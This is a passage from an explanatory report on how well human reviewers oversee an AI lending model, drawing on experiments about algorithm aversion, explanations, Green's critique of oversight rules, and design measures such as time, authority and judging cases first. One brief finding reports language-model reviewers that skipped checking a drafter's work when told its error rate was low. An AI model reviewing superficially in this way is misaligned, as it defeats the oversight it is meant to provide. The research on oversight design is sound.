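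Yet they did not follow either type closely. Even when the model rated one applicant much higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. The two results are compatible because a weak influence on every choice can still shift the total against women. If a lender's officers departed from the software that often, the lender would probably assume they were thinking for themselves, and would discover the discrimination only by comparing outcomes between groups.

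The experiment used small games instead of real jobs and loans, so the effects may differ in size in real decisions. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals described pressures that an ordinary workplace would probably increase. They put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The lender could do this with the figures from its planted cases.

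### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An officer who could see why the model estimated a risk of 60% might be better at spotting a wrong estimate. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this idea in experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its estimate.

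People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates but did not follow them more closely. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted them. This weakens one argument for readable models, though not the main one. A manager who reads a scorecard before approving it can spend days considering a strange weight, while an officer with a queue of applications sees the same weights for a few minutes.

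A broader review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024 combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no clear difference to this gap. The result depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust the machine.

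If the lender's model is more accurate than its officers, the review therefore gives the lender little reason to expect fewer errors from having officers check every case. Most of these experiments predate explanations written by language models, which are easier to read than a list of weights.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested such explanations on questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for admission to American law schools. Every participant saw an AI's answer, and most also got further help.

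| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Going by the figures, the AI was right on 60% of the questions. Three of the four groups would have done better by copying its answers, and only the group given a language model's explanation beat it. This is encouraging, but the groups were small, apparently about 20 people each. Even the best group was wrong on more than half of the questions the AI got wrong.

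*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources that people could check reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

The tasks may explain much of the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to judge an answer, so a reader can test each step of an explanation and notice where it fails. A false factual claim can sound as reasonable as a true one, and the reader needs another source to check it. Reviewing a loan decision is more like checking a factual claim, because a loan officer can't tell from an explanation that cites a missed payment whether the applicant was the one who missed it.

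Showing reviewers arguments for both sides can also help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions with the help of an older language model, and some first read its arguments for each of the two possible answers. When the model's own guess was wrong, those who had read the arguments were more accurate than those who had not. But the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and they found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

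### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that these policies do more harm than good. Some ban decisions made solely by software, some stress that staff keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human input. All assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that experiments mostly show they can't.

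He thinks such rules make a flawed system seem acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing out that a person has the final say. He thinks they also shift blame onto the reviewer. If the lender's network misjudges self-employed applicants and an officer approves the refusals, the lender can say that the officer should have noticed, although its managers chose the network and gave her 200 cases a day. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make the same point about badly designed oversight, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so.

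Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the plan and reject it. Walter (2023) proposed a similar rule for the AI Act, under which nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

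His criticism fits the lender in the example, whose officers add 40 errors a year while appearing to provide a safeguard. But not all the evidence supports his argument. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts much of the criticism, including the irony that developers build these systems to outperform people and then appoint people to supervise them. It also cites cases in which operators identified a system's errors.

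Comparisons of accuracy also tend to leave out one of the main benefits of review, which is that an applicant's complaint may give the officer a fact the model never had. In many of these experiments, the person and the AI judge the same information. An officer who is worse than the model at estimating risk from an application form may still be much better at deciding a complaint that includes new facts.

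### What improves review

**Time** is the easiest condition to check. At 12 minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 2,000 hours, more than one officer's working year. At one minute each, they take 167 hours, but an officer can do little more in a minute than read the model's output. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have to decide quickly, as the people assessing tissue samples did.

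A lender that can't spare 2,000 hours for review should review fewer cases and choose those most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 300 of the 500 errors are among the 2,000 decisions closest to the 40% threshold. If officers review only those, and still reverse 30% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, they correct 90 errors and introduce 34. Total errors fall from 500 to 444, with a fifth of the work and no improvement in the officers' judgement. Review reduces errors in this group because officers are 15 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, and there are fewer than six right decisions for each wrong one.

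**Authority** requires more than the ability to reverse a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that officers be able to overrule the software without damaging their careers, which could happen if managers judged them by cases closed per day. Responsibility must also be clear, and adding a second reviewer does not always help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave the checking to the other. The Joint Research Centre's experiment also suggests that officers with full authority will sometimes use it to favour people they prefer, so the lender should compare their reversals between groups, as it would the model's decisions.

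**Independent information**, such as payslips, the credit bureau's record and the applicant's own comments, lets an officer check the facts behind an estimate. Software can help her search it. When a borrower doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, a court may issue a default judgment for the creditor, and someone has to check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites relevant passages in those documents. The assistant improved people's accuracy by 6.0% and cut their review time by more than 25%. It may have done better than many of the tools in Vaccaro's review because it directed people to evidence they could read for themselves.

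Officers also need to know how often the model is wrong. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers who believed a drafter made mistakes 3% of the time, when the true figure was 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Those who knew the true figure looked something up every time. The reviewers were language models, so the result is only weak evidence about people, but it applies to a lender that has one model check another.

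**Judging the case first** prevents the model's output from influencing the officer's initial view. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists among the ways to make people weigh the evidence themselves. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, so a lender should expect some resistance from its staff. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard.

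Recording the first judgement also gives an auditor direct evidence of the model's influence. If an officer writes "grant", sees the 60% and changes her decision to "refuse", the lender has a record of the change. Across several hundred planted cases, the lender can count how often officers changed a right judgement to a wrong one after seeing the output, and how often they changed a wrong one to a right one. Without the first judgement, an officer who gave in to the model looks the same as one who agreed with it from the start.

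The lender should repeat its tests even after a good result, because reviewers' habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier practice. Repeating the tests is particularly important after the lender changes the model, since a more accurate model requires reviewers to be more selective.

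If the officers still spoil more decisions than they correct, the lender should stop having them check every case. It must still offer human review, because applicants have a right to it under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, and Article 14 of the AI Act will require oversight of the system as a whole. But it can have its officers review only complaints, cases near the threshold and applications with new evidence, and have someone else monitor the model's overall results. It should also stop citing the officers' signatures as evidence that its other decisions are right.
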